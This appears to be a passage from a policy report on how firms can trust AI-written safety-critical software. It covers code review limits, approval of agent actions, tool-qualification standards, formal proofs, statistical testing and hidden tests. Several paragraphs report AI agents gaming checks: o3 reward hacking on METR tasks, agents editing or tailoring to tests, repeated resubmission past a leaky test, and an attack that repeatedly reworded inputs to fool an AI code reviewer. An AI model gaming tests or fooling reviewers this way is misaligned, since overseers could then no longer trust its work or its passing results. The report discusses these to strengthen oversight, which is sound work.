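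The way students reviewed the agent's work may have affected how well they understood it. Those who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But these groups had only seven and six students, and the careful reviewers already knew more about programming. Even the careful reviewers understood less than the average student in the chatbot group. Students understood shorter programs better, which suggests that a firm could make review easier by requiring its agents to write less code.

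This experiment measured students' understanding and didn't test whether they could find faults. The students worked for course credit with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and didn't know they would be questioned afterwards. A professional who has to sign off an infusion pump has stronger reasons to pay attention. Still, the result bears directly on accountability, because a firm that must explain a design would normally ask the person who reviewed it.

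### When there is too much to read

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, mostly at large technology companies, and surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines of code to 10,000 or 20,000. "There is really no way to read it," this person added. "People have started to give up." Another had submitted more than 100,000 lines in six months without writing any by hand.

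These are recollections from enthusiastic users and shouldn't be taken to represent the whole industry. According to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers spend 10% to 15% of their time on code review, which is four to six hours in a 40-hour week. Even at the lower figure of 10,000 lines, a reviewer with six hours would have about two seconds for each line.

Lyu and colleagues use the term *comprehension debt* for what builds up when a team accepts code before anyone can explain or safely change it. Teams often take on this debt knowingly, because the code works and a deadline is close. One response is to hand maintenance back to the AI, with an agent diagnosing and fixing each bug and the team rerunning its tests. Only 54% of survey respondents thought this was effective, and it leaves the team no better able to explain the code. That may not matter for a game, but a pump maker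 that did this would struggle to tell an inspector why the calculator rounds down.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found much more careful behaviour in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others. All nine who supervised an agent in their own field reviewed every change it made. Three working outside their field did not necessarily read the code, but they watched what the agent decided and how the program behaved, and stepped in when something looked wrong.

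The developers in that study knew that researchers were watching, each session lasted 45 minutes, and the survey deliberately recruited people interested in AI. Agents also produced less code in 2025. A developer who reviews carefully for 45 minutes could still give up by the end of a week with 20,000 lines to review. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar work is more useful, because it suggests that a pharmacist who commissions a dose calculator will judge it by its behaviour, as the code is outside their expertise.

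### Approving what an agent does

A reviewer who reads all the code can still miss something a coding agent did while writing it. An agent working on a dose calculator might delete records from a test database, install an outside component or read a file of patient data. Some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code. Coding agents therefore often ask a developer for permission before they act.

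Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure for the others was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. So a firm can't assume that developers who review code carefully also supervise the agent carefully.

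Knowing about security or privacy problems didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among those aware of such a problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which they needed to consider because heavy users may both hear of more problems and grow tired of approval requests.

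Most worryingly, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, the sample doesn't represent pump makers or truck companies, and we can't tell from the survey whether any harm followed. Still, the result is some evidence against the assumption that people in safety-critical work will be more careful.

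Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Most of the others would have little besides the code to show a court after an accident.

### Where people improve the result

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, which summarises the review. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

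People and AI together sometimes do better than either alone. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone scored 73%, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Across the studies, the combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they were worse. A likely reason is that someone who knows birds well can tell when to overrule the AI, while someone who is poor at spotting fake reviews will often overrule it when it is right.

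Rules that rely on human review may become harder to justify as AI improves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted group. A JAMA essay that Medical Economics covered in August argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. If so, requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis could eventually harm patients.

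The argument is strongest for tasks where the AI and the person see the same information and the right answer is clear. Much hospital and warehouse work isn't like that. A nurse may know that a patient has just vomited a dose that the record shows as given. A warehouse supervisor may have seen workers standing on pallets, which the scheduler's specification doesn't mention.

People who supervise coding agents also seem to notice that an agent is doing the wrong task more readily than they notice mistakes in the details. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, the most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half mentioned an overcomplicated approach, and about half mentioned changes beyond the request. Only 34% cited a risky command. An engineer who never reads the rounding code may still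 notice that the agent has built a calculator for adults when the ward treats children.

### What a check needs in order to work

Most obviously, reviewers need time, because even the most skilled person can't understand a line of dosing code every two seconds. Managers can add reviewers or limit how much the agents produce, but at the software company that He and colleagues studied, output grew twice as fast as the pool of reviewers.

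Overseers also need the right kind of competence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two kinds of suitable overseer: subject experts, who can judge whether an output is right, and people trained to detect AI failures. General instruction seems a poor substitute, given how the physicians with 20 hours of it performed. Htin would require training in how a system fails, and US railway regulators already have a similar rule, under which staff must learn the limits of automatic train control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that training include cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

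A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system under review. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. An AI's explanation of its own answer doesn't reliably help, and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. A second opinion seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, in which half of the cases came with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The physicians received both aids together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

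In software, the independent information can be a check that the developer runs without going through the agent. In *Generation and Verification* (2026), Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues gave nine developers of automotive software an assistant with separate tools for writing, editing and verifying code. During a two-week pilot, the developers used the verifying tool most, including on code they had written themselves. This shows that they wanted such a check, but the pilot didn't measure how many faults it caught. For a dose calculator, the independent information could be as simple as 50 doses a pharmacist works out by hand from the guideline before seeing the calculator's answers.

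Reviewers must be able to refuse without being penalized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that authority to override a system means little if overriding harms the career of someone judged by throughput. A nominal right to reject changes may mean little at a company that has told its staff to double their output. Banking's idea of effective challenge addresses this by giving validators enough standing to delay a launch, although US banks may now ignore that guidance.

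Finally, people need to learn whether they were right. A radiologist may hear months later that a patient had cancer after all, but an engineer who approves a faulty change may never find out. In airport security, screening machines insert false images of weapons into some X-rays of passengers' bags, then show the screener whether they spotted each one. This makes threats seem less rare and measures how many the screener catches.

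A software firm could do the same by planting known faults in some of the changes it sends for review. Suppose it plants 20 and the reviewer finds 12 of them, along with six real faults. The reviewer's catch rate is about 60%, so there were probably about ten real faults in total, and about four remain. With only 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would leave between one and eleven real faults undiscovered. The method also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. They may be easier, because the faults a firm thinks of planting are likely to be the kind its reviewers already look for.

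## How have engineers dealt with tools that produce other tools?

Engineers relied on code written by other programs long before AI wrote any. Programmers write in a language such as C, and a program called a *compiler* translates their work into the instructions that a processor runs. Hardly anyone reads those instructions, even when they control an infusion pump. Safety-critical industries gradually settled on a rule for compilers and similar programs. Engineers must either show that the program is reliable or check its output as if they didn't trust it.

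The standards call these programs tools, but this report calls them *engineering tools* to avoid confusion with finished products such as the dose calculator. A designing system is also an engineering tool, though an unusual one.

### How engineers came to trust compilers

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr spent three years testing C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 new bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every ordinary compiler they tested sometimes turned a valid program into wrong instructions without warning.

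Engineers have traditionally guarded against faulty tools with test suites. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense required compilers for its Ada language to pass a large standard set of test programs before it would certify them. Passing showed that a compiler handled those programs, and users had to hope that their own were similar enough.

Engineers can also check each translation separately. If a second program can prove that a particular output matches its input, the compiler's general reliability matters much less. Copilot, a NASA-backed system unrelated to the AI assistant of the same name, turns short descriptions of what to monitor into C code. A separate verifier then tries to prove that each piece of generated code behaves as described. This check is worthwhile because, according to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the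 generator had at times produced code that read past the end of a buffer and code that would not compile.

The most demanding approach is to prove the compiler correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its output behaves like the source program. Yang and colleagues tested a version from early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. They had found bugs in earlier versions, in parts the proof did not cover.

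### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation has the most detailed rules, in a standard called DO-330. It covers *tool qualification*, the formal process of showing that people can rely on an engineering tool. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the aviation software standards, explains that a project needs qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies the tool's output. Compilers normally need no qualification because engineers test the finished software, which also tests the compiler's work.

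According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, from a company that sells test software, qualification of an engineering tool must provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces. This standard doesn't require the tool to be perfect if the people it replaces weren't.

The required rigour depends partly on what the engineering tool could do wrong, which the standard sorts into three criteria. Criterion 1 covers any tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, since it could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers ordinary checking tools, which could only miss an error. Criterion 2 covers checking tools whose results the team also uses to justify dropping some other check.

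The other fact is how critical the aircraft software is. Level A software could contribute to a catastrophe if it failed, while level D software could cause only minor trouble. The two facts together determine a tool qualification level (TQL), from 1, the strictest, to 5. The combinations below come from *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), in which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recognises DO-330 as an acceptable method.

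| | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1: could insert an error** | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| **Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other checks** | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **Criterion 3: could miss an error** | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An aircraft maker might use a code generator to turn control diagrams into C code for level A flight software. The code goes into the aircraft, so criterion 1 applies and the generator needs TQL-1, which has 76 objectives. The generator's developer must write down every rule for translating a diagram into code, check that the rules are right and test that the generator follows them. According to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), this takes about as much effort as developing the flight software itself. Once the generator is qualified,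 the aircraft maker no longer has to compare the code with the diagrams. It still has to check the diagrams, because the generator will reproduce any mistake in them. Alternatively, it can leave the generator unqualified and review all the generated code against the diagrams.

Suppose the same team uses a checker that scans source code for breaches of its coding rules, such as a ban on functions that call themselves. The checker can miss a breach but can't add one to the code, so it needs only TQL-5, even for level A software. TQL-5 has 14 objectives and requires no information about how the vendor built the checker. The team writes down what it needs the checker to do, installs and tests it on the computers it will use, and considers whether any known problems matter. If the team also wanted to skip some later tests because the checker had found nothing, criterion 2 would apply and the checker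 would need TQL-4, which requires a full description of its functions and evidence that it performs them.

*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that the team using an engineering tool is responsible for qualifying it, and that the qualification applies only to a specific project. Vendors often sell a kit of documents and tests to help. The company that makes the product remains accountable, but it depends heavily on what the tool vendor will disclose.

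### Cars and industrial machinery

The automotive standard ISO 26262 considers the quality of later checks when determining whether an engineering tool needs qualification. A carmaker first rates the *tool impact* as TI1 if the tool cannot introduce or hide an error in the vehicle, and TI2 otherwise. The carmaker then rates *tool error detection*, its confidence that it would prevent or catch a wrong output, from TD1 (high) to TD3. Together, these ratings determine the tool confidence level. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 is level 1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool is level 2 if rated TD2 and level 3 if rated TD3.

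A generator that writes a truck's braking code is clearly TI2. If engineers rarely examine the code, it is probably also TD3, and the carmaker must qualify it. If the carmaker thoroughly tests every version of the code, the rating might improve to TD1, which would remove the need for qualification even though the generator hadn't changed. This gives carmakers an obvious incentive to claim TD1, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that the claim needs strong arguments and evidence.

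A carmaker that must qualify an engineering tool can cite the tool's service record, assess how the vendor developed it, test it against its requirements, or show that the vendor followed a safety standard. ISO 26262 favours the last two for the most dangerous functions. *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a 2013 slide deck from the certification company TÜV SÜD, notes that a service record is hard to use because engineering tools often change and customers use them differently.

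IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, is simpler. It might apply to the emergency stop on a warehouse vehicle. It sorts engineering tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the running software. T2 tools test or check the software and could miss a fault. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that becomes part of the software. The user needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation, and must qualify each new version.

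EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, criticised this scheme for neither scaling the requirements for T2 and T3 to the danger involved nor asking users to analyse the risk from errors in an engineering tool. The standard's examples of T1 include requirements-management programs that generate no code. An AI system that only drafted requirements might therefore be T1 and need no qualification, even though a wrong requirement can do as much damage as wrong code. The planned third edition, as EL-Sayed described it, would consider impact, error detection and danger together, which is closer to the automotive method.

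### What the FDA's guidance covers

Medical device makers have lighter rules. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that a manufacturer uses to make devices or run its quality system, and explicitly includes AI. The manufacturer identifies what each function is for, then decides whether its failure could foreseeably compromise safety. If so, the function has a high process risk and normally needs more rigorous testing. Otherwise, the manufacturer can often rely on informal testing or, for some functions, on the vendor's work. In both cases, the manufacturer records what it tested, what problems it found and why the software is acceptable.

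In one of FDA's examples, a system orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, the function does not have a high process risk, because that person should reject the wrong ones. If the system also does the checking, the risk is high. This is the same principle as in aviation. The lower rating is justified only if the person's check is reliable.

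The guidance does not cover the design verification and validation of software that is itself a medical device or part of one. It covers an AI system that inspects finished pumps, and probably one that maintains the pumps' design file. But it has no recommendations for verifying a dose calculator that a coding agent wrote. For that, FDA refers manufacturers to its older guidance on software validation. IEC 62304 requires makers of riskier software to plan and control their development tools, but it has no equivalent of aviation's five levels.

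FDA also accepts that a manufacturer may be unable to audit its software vendor, and suggests alternatives such as reviewing the vendor's certifications and development practices. That may be realistic for a small pump maker dealing with a large AI company. Such a review would be weak evidence if nobody checked the agent's code.

### Could a designing system qualify?

Suppose the pump maker wants to qualify its coding agent so that nobody has to check the dose calculator's code. No rule requires a pump maker to use DO-330, but the standard is designed so that other industries can adopt it. Criterion 1 would apply because the agent writes part of the product. A calculator that could kill a patient would presumably be treated like level A software, which would make the agent TQL-1. The pump maker would then need documented requirements for all the agent's functions and a description of its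 internal design, checked at each stage. Nobody could write these documents for a language model, because it learns its behaviour from data and has no list of rules to base them on.

TQL-5 looks more attainable because it treats the engineering tool as a black box. An AI system that looked for faults in code without changing it might qualify if the team could show that it reliably found them. Pothon describes how the team could then record the system's performance and use that record to claim more credit later. But *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical uses of Linux, asks whether anyone can estimate how often such a system would miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

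ELISA's other concern is that AI output is probabilistic, which fits poorly with a process based on predictability. The 1992 version of the aviation software standard allowed qualification only for engineering tools that produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. AI systems often don't meet that condition. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one question to a language model 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). Small rounding differences, which depended on how many requests the server was handling together, caused the variation. After the company changed the server's arithmetic, all 1,000 answers matched.

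A firm can therefore make an AI system repeatable if it controls the computers and *pins* the model, meaning it keeps using one fixed copy. Pinning also prevents the supplier from changing the model without notice. The firm must also pin everything else that affects the agent's work, including its instructions, the programs it can run and any websites it reads.

Suppliers eventually withdraw old models, so a firm can't keep a pinned version for ever. Under IEC 61508, the firm would have to qualify the replacement. DO-330 lets a firm analyse a change and repeat only the affected checks, which works well when a compiler's vendor can list what it altered. The supplier of a retrained AI model can't list every behaviour that changed, so the firm might have to repeat every check. Until it finished, it would be using an older model that may make more mistakes than the new one.

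Even perfect repeatability wouldn't show that the agent's work is right, because the agent could make the same rounding error every time. Tan (2026) writes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that "repeatability is not validation". Tests of a compiler also apply more widely than tests of an agent, because the compiler uses the same translation rules across many programs. An agent that designs a good calculator from a request that mentions "weight in kilograms" might make different choices when the request mentions "body mass".

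The pump maker could measure the agent's reliability statistically instead. It would need about 3,000 independent tasks without a fault to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong, by the same arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles driven by driverless cars. The result would apply only to that version of the agent and to similar tasks. The firm would also need checks that could recognise a fault in any of the 3,000 tasks, and if it had those, it could use them directly on the calculator.

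Pinning does not make vague instructions precise. Engineers can determine whether a compiler's translation is right because its input has a defined meaning, but an instruction such as "Write a dose calculator for the children's ward" has no single correct translation. The agent must decide how to handle premature babies, missing weights and rounding. The pump maker could specify these choices in advance, making the agent's task more like a compiler's, but then people would be doing much of the design again.

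An agent may also change the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes, or write code that passes them without solving the problem. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see the whole scoring method in the research tasks. Newer models may behave differently, but the comparison suggests keeping some tests where the agent can neither read nor edit them. DO-330 similarly requires that when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one, the unqualified tool cannot interfere with the check.

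### Checking the output instead

Because a system that designs tools is so hard to qualify, the practical choice is to treat it as untrusted and check its output. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called FORGE that does this for Java controllers. An AI model drafts the code, other software converts it into mathematical models, and three verifiers test those models against the requirements. Any failure goes back to the AI model as an instruction to fix the code. On three robot controllers, all 15 runs with this feedback ended with code that passed every check, while none of 30 single attempts without it did.

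To use FORGE, the researchers first had to specify what they wanted in detail, with between 23 and 81 requirements for each robot. The approach also depends on the software that converts the code into mathematical models, because a faulty conversion could hide a real error. In aviation, this conversion software might itself need qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms that, for TQL-1 to TQL-4, developers must also qualify any software they used to build or verify an engineering tool if nobody verifies that software's output.

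DO-330 also warns against a single error affecting both an engineering tool and its checker. Pothon lists separate development teams and different technical approaches as possible precautions. Using AI systems from two companies may not be enough. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. In that research, the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. A pump maker would probably get more independence from a simple program that recalculates each dose than from a second AI reviewer.

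### What regulators have decided so far

Aviation has the clearest position. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) said that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". It said a company that relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is essentially the compiler rule, with no exception for AI.

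Aviation still lacks detailed requirements for generative AI and for aircraft design by AI. EASA's first proposed rules on AI, from November 2025, leave generative AI to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. *BWB and AI* (2026), by the consultancy JDA Solutions, reports that no FAA rule or circular covers aircraft design by AI. JDA Solutions expects the FAA to hold AI-generated designs to existing safety requirements. This is one consultancy's reading, but it is consistent with how the FAA treats other engineering tools.

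Standards bodies are working on the problem. A draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). An aviation standard, ED-324, was due by the end of 2026, but Tan describes it as a development process for machine learning components, so it may not help much with an AI system that writes ordinary code. ELISA's workshop slides recommend keeping a human in the loop until the qualification standard is updated.

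The value of that recommendation depends on how well the human reviews the code. A tired engineer who approves 20,000 lines a week would not provide what EASA calls full verification. The word "independently" is harder to apply because EASA's paper does not define it. A company can't tell whether tests written by the same agent, or a review by a different AI system, would count.

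## What evidence can replace reading the design?

If nobody will read every line an AI agent writes, and the agent is too hard to qualify, a firm needs other grounds for accepting the agent's designs. It can check a design against fixed rules, prove that the design has some property, test it on a sample of cases, add a simpler component that limits what it can do, or have an authorised person judge it. Most tools will need several of these methods, because each leaves something out.

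In Tan's October 2026 framework for AI-assisted engineering, engineers choose a method for each unit of work instead of for a whole project. They first decide whether to use AI, and they keep established software if it already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile. Where AI may produce the result, they use a deterministic check if they have one, a calibrated statistical test if they don't, and an authorised person's decision if they have neither.

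Tan declines to rank these methods because they guarantee different things. If a check is sound, passing it shows that one design meets its specification. A statistical test limits the error rate across many designs of the same kind. An authorised person's signature shows who accepted the design, which matters for accountability, but not that the design is right.

### Checking a design against fixed rules

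A deterministic check, which always gives the same verdict on the same design, can cover every possible input to a small tool. Suppose a pump's dose calculator accepts weights from 0.4 to 150 kilograms in steps of 0.1, and the ward uses 20 drug concentrations. That makes 29,940 combinations, and a computer can compare all of them with independently calculated doses in seconds. The comparison would expose a lookup table that gives a 1.4-kilogram baby the dose for 1 kilogram, which a test of whole-number weights would miss. The check would be incomplete if the calculator's answer also depended on anything else, such as a value left over from the previous patient.

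Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam that runs along an aircraft's wing. Tan divided the work into 17 units and fixed the rules for each before starting. AI output entered the analysis through an automatic check in only one unit. Six units relied on established software and ten on human judgement, including four in which a person decided whether to accept an AI draft.

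Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the spar's three-dimensional shape, without access to the checking software, to a reference program that an engineer had adopted, or to any later result. The checking software ran the program, measured the shape and compared its outlines, holes and stiffeners with an approved specification. Tan had already tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately spoiled versions of the reference program, and it classified all of them correctly. The AI's first attempt passed all 23 checks. As Tan acknowledges, one success is little evidence of how often the model would succeed, so confidence has to come from the checker.

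The stress analysis was less straightforward. Engineers estimate stress by dividing a part into a mesh of small elements and calculating the stress in each. If a finer mesh gives much the same answer, they have more reason to trust it. Tan had required the answers from the two finest meshes to agree within 5%. In the flange, a flat strip along the edge of the beam, the peak stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a difference of 26% of the higher figure. Even the higher figure was only 53% of the stress at which the metal would start to deform permanently, so an engineer in a hurry might well have passed it. Tan's rules required the meshes to agree even when the stress was low, so all four stress criteria went to human judgement, while the buckling criteria passed.

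The rule itself was partly at fault. Tan had expected an artificial stress peak where the model clamps one end of the spar, and had excluded that area. The highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the model applies the load, and the rule did not allow for that. Tan later found that the stress in the middle of the flange changed by only about 0.2% between meshes, but kept the verdict because the original rule did not include this comparison. The stress in a stiffener had also failed to settle, and a similar check did not resolve it.

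Tan wrote the rules, ran the analysis once and made the human judgements, all on one idealised part. The study therefore shows that engineers can apply the framework, but not that applying it makes designs safer. It does show why a firm should set its acceptance rules before it sees the results, because without such rules an agent or a tired engineer could easily have found a reason to pass the flange.

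### What a formal proof leaves out

A scheduler that controls 50 vehicles can be in far more situations than anyone could test. A formal proof can cover all of them by showing that a property follows from the code, or from a model of the code.

Different proof tools find different faults. FORGE, the system that Wei and colleagues built to check AI-written robot controllers, uses three. Dafny checks whether each step meets its stated conditions. FDR4 checks for ways the whole controller could get stuck or loop forever. Isabelle checks for states that have no permitted next operation, and for broken rules about stored values. In one case, a gas-detecting robot had a final state in which it stopped. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but Isabelle's proof failed until the AI model added an idle step. The original behaviour was harmless, so the stricter check took some time and did not prevent an accident,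 but the extra time is usually worthwhile.

Wei and colleagues also repeated the experiment without showing the AI model any proof results. The AI revised its code until it compiled and converted cleanly into mathematical models. In all 15 runs, the finished code still failed at least one proof tool. In six runs only Dafny found a failure, and in two only Isabelle did, so a team that had dropped either tool would have accepted some faulty code.

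A proof can also succeed because the condition being proved is empty. FORGE originally generated some conditions that amounted to "true", which every program satisfies, and a count of successful proofs would not have revealed the problem. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates that produced these conditions and added an audit for empty ones.

FORGE also forbids the AI model to use some Java features, because the conversion software can't handle them. The model complied once it had the rules. A firm could require its agents to write code in a style that is easy to check, even if human programmers would find that style tedious.

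A proof, however thorough, applies only to the specification. Engineers could correctly prove that the warehouse scheduler never sends a vehicle into a zone where a floor sensor registers a person, and a vehicle could still hit the worker on the pallet, whom the sensors miss. To get from the specification to the requirement that vehicles never hit anyone, the engineers would also need the sensors to register every person, and the sensors do not. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made the general point in 1997 that a specification satisfies a requirement only in combination with knowledge of the setting, and Tan builds on this point.

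Tan therefore distinguishes a checker's *soundness* (whether it correctly applies the specification) from the specification's *fidelity* (whether it captures the requirement). Engineers can sometimes prove soundness, but they generally can't prove fidelity when the requirement is in ordinary language. Somebody has to judge fidelity instead, and the specification may still be wrong after that judgement is recorded as an approval.

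Poor fidelity can leave a firm worse off than before it used AI. Suppose the firm accepts an agent's design whenever it passes a sound check, and otherwise has its engineers do the job as they always did. Tan shows that the share of good designs then changes by

*a* × (*q* − *g*),

where *a* is the share of jobs on which the agent's design passes, *q* is the engineers' error rate on those same jobs, and *g* is the share of passing designs that meet the specification but not the requirement. If *a* is 90%, *q* is 2% and *g* is 3%, the firm ends up with 0.9 more bad designs in every 100 jobs, even though the checker made no mistakes. If *g* is 0.5%, it ends up with 1.35 fewer.

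The formula assumes that the engineers do the remaining jobs as well as before. It also uses their error rate on the jobs where the agent passed, which may be the easy ones. The hardest quantity to find is *g*, because a firm that knew which cases its specification missed would presumably have added them. The firm has to look for those cases, for example by watching the warehouse floor or having a second team derive the specification independently.

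### How many tests are enough?

A firm that cannot check every input or prove the property it needs can test a sample. If it sees no failures in *n* independent trials, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The figure of 275 million miles for driverless cars comes from the same calculation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Trials needed, with one failure | Trials a year for 50 redesigns, with no failures |
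|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 299 | about 470 | about 15,000 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 150,000 |
| **1 in 10,000** | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that each redesign must be tested from scratch. Whether 1.5 million trials a year is too many depends on the tool. A computer can run that many dose calculations in a few minutes, if it has correct answers to compare them with. Simulating a warehouse shift 1.5 million times, at a minute each, would take one computer nearly three years, so three computers running all year could just finish in time. If a clinician has to judge each result, 1.5 million trials a year is more than most manufacturers could manage.

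Requiring all-new evidence for each version of a tool is sometimes too strict. The firm can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and examine only the cases where their outputs differ. If an agent changed only one rounding rule, most of the old evidence should still apply. If it rewrote everything, matching outputs on the tested inputs are reassuring, but they don't show that the versions agree on other inputs.

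The trials also have to resemble actual use. Suppose one patient in 1,000 weighs less than 1.5 kilograms. A random sample of 30,000 patients would include about 30 of them, and even if the tool worked for all 30, its failure rate in that group could still be nearly 10%. A firm that wants its tool to work for premature babies should deliberately test it on them and report those results separately.

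A firm can apply the same statistics to a stream of designs instead of to one tool. It would fix the version of the designing system, define the kind of job, and use a sample of results marked by experts to set a threshold for accepting future designs. Tan would also have the firm state what share of designs the test accepts, because a test that rejects nearly everything can easily have a low error rate. The guarantee no longer holds if the designing system or the kind of job changes materially, and it isn't available for one-off work such as the wing spar.

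Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that the evidence for a tool containing a general-purpose AI model can stop being valid when the supplier updates that model. An AI-written calculator that uses only ordinary arithmetic doesn't have this problem.

### Repeated attempts and hidden tests

It is normally acceptable to improve work that failed a test and try again, but an AI agent can do this hundreds of times in a night, which gives bad designs many chances to pass. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of bad designs. If the agent submits 20 independent designs, all bad, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the firm keeps only the result for the design that passed, its records will contain one success on an apparently reliable test and none of the failures.

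Designs from one agent usually resemble one another, which would tend to push the chance below 64%. But if the agent sees why each design failed, the chance could be higher, because it can adjust the next design to suit the test. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite research on automated code review in which an attacker repeatedly reworded the description of a change and tried it on a private copy of the review system. The attack eventually succeeded in every case.

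FORGE seems to contradict this, since it deliberately returns every failure to the AI model and works much better as a result. But it uses a sound proof tool, which never accepts a design that breaks the specification, however many times the model tries. Tests that sample inputs and reviewers who sometimes miss things don't provide this protection. Even with a sound checker, repeated attempts may lead the model to a design that exploits a gap in the specification.

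An agent can also score well because it was given the rules. When Zinovyeva and colleagues compared AI-generated C code with production code by engineers at AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier, the generated code broke fewer coding rules. They do not conclude that it was better code, because the AI models had the rules in their instructions, and the checkers looked for simple patterns in the text and could not follow data through a program.

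One remedy is a hidden test set, which the agent can neither read nor edit. The firm gives the agent a separate set to practise on and saves the hidden one for the final design. If the agent has only tailored its design to the practice tests, the design will probably fail the hidden ones, as long as the two sets differ enough.

Hiding the tests isn't enough if the agent may resubmit as often as it likes. The 64% would still apply, and the agent would learn a little more about the tests' contents from each verdict. The firm also needs to limit and record the attempts. In the wing-spar study, Tan allowed at most three. If a test passes 5% of bad designs, three independent bad attempts would still have a 14% chance of producing a pass.

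A better safeguard is to test the successful design again on a fresh set of hidden tests. If the second set also passes 5% of bad designs, independently of the first, the chance of accepting a bad design after 20 attempts falls from 64% to about 3%. If the design fails, the firm has to start again with new tests, which somebody has to write. Having the designing system write them would save work, but it might omit the same cases it overlooked in the design.

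### Can one AI system review another?

A firm with too much code for its staff to read can have AI systems review it, as the software company studied by He and colleagues did. The value of adding reviewers depends on whether they miss the same faults. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

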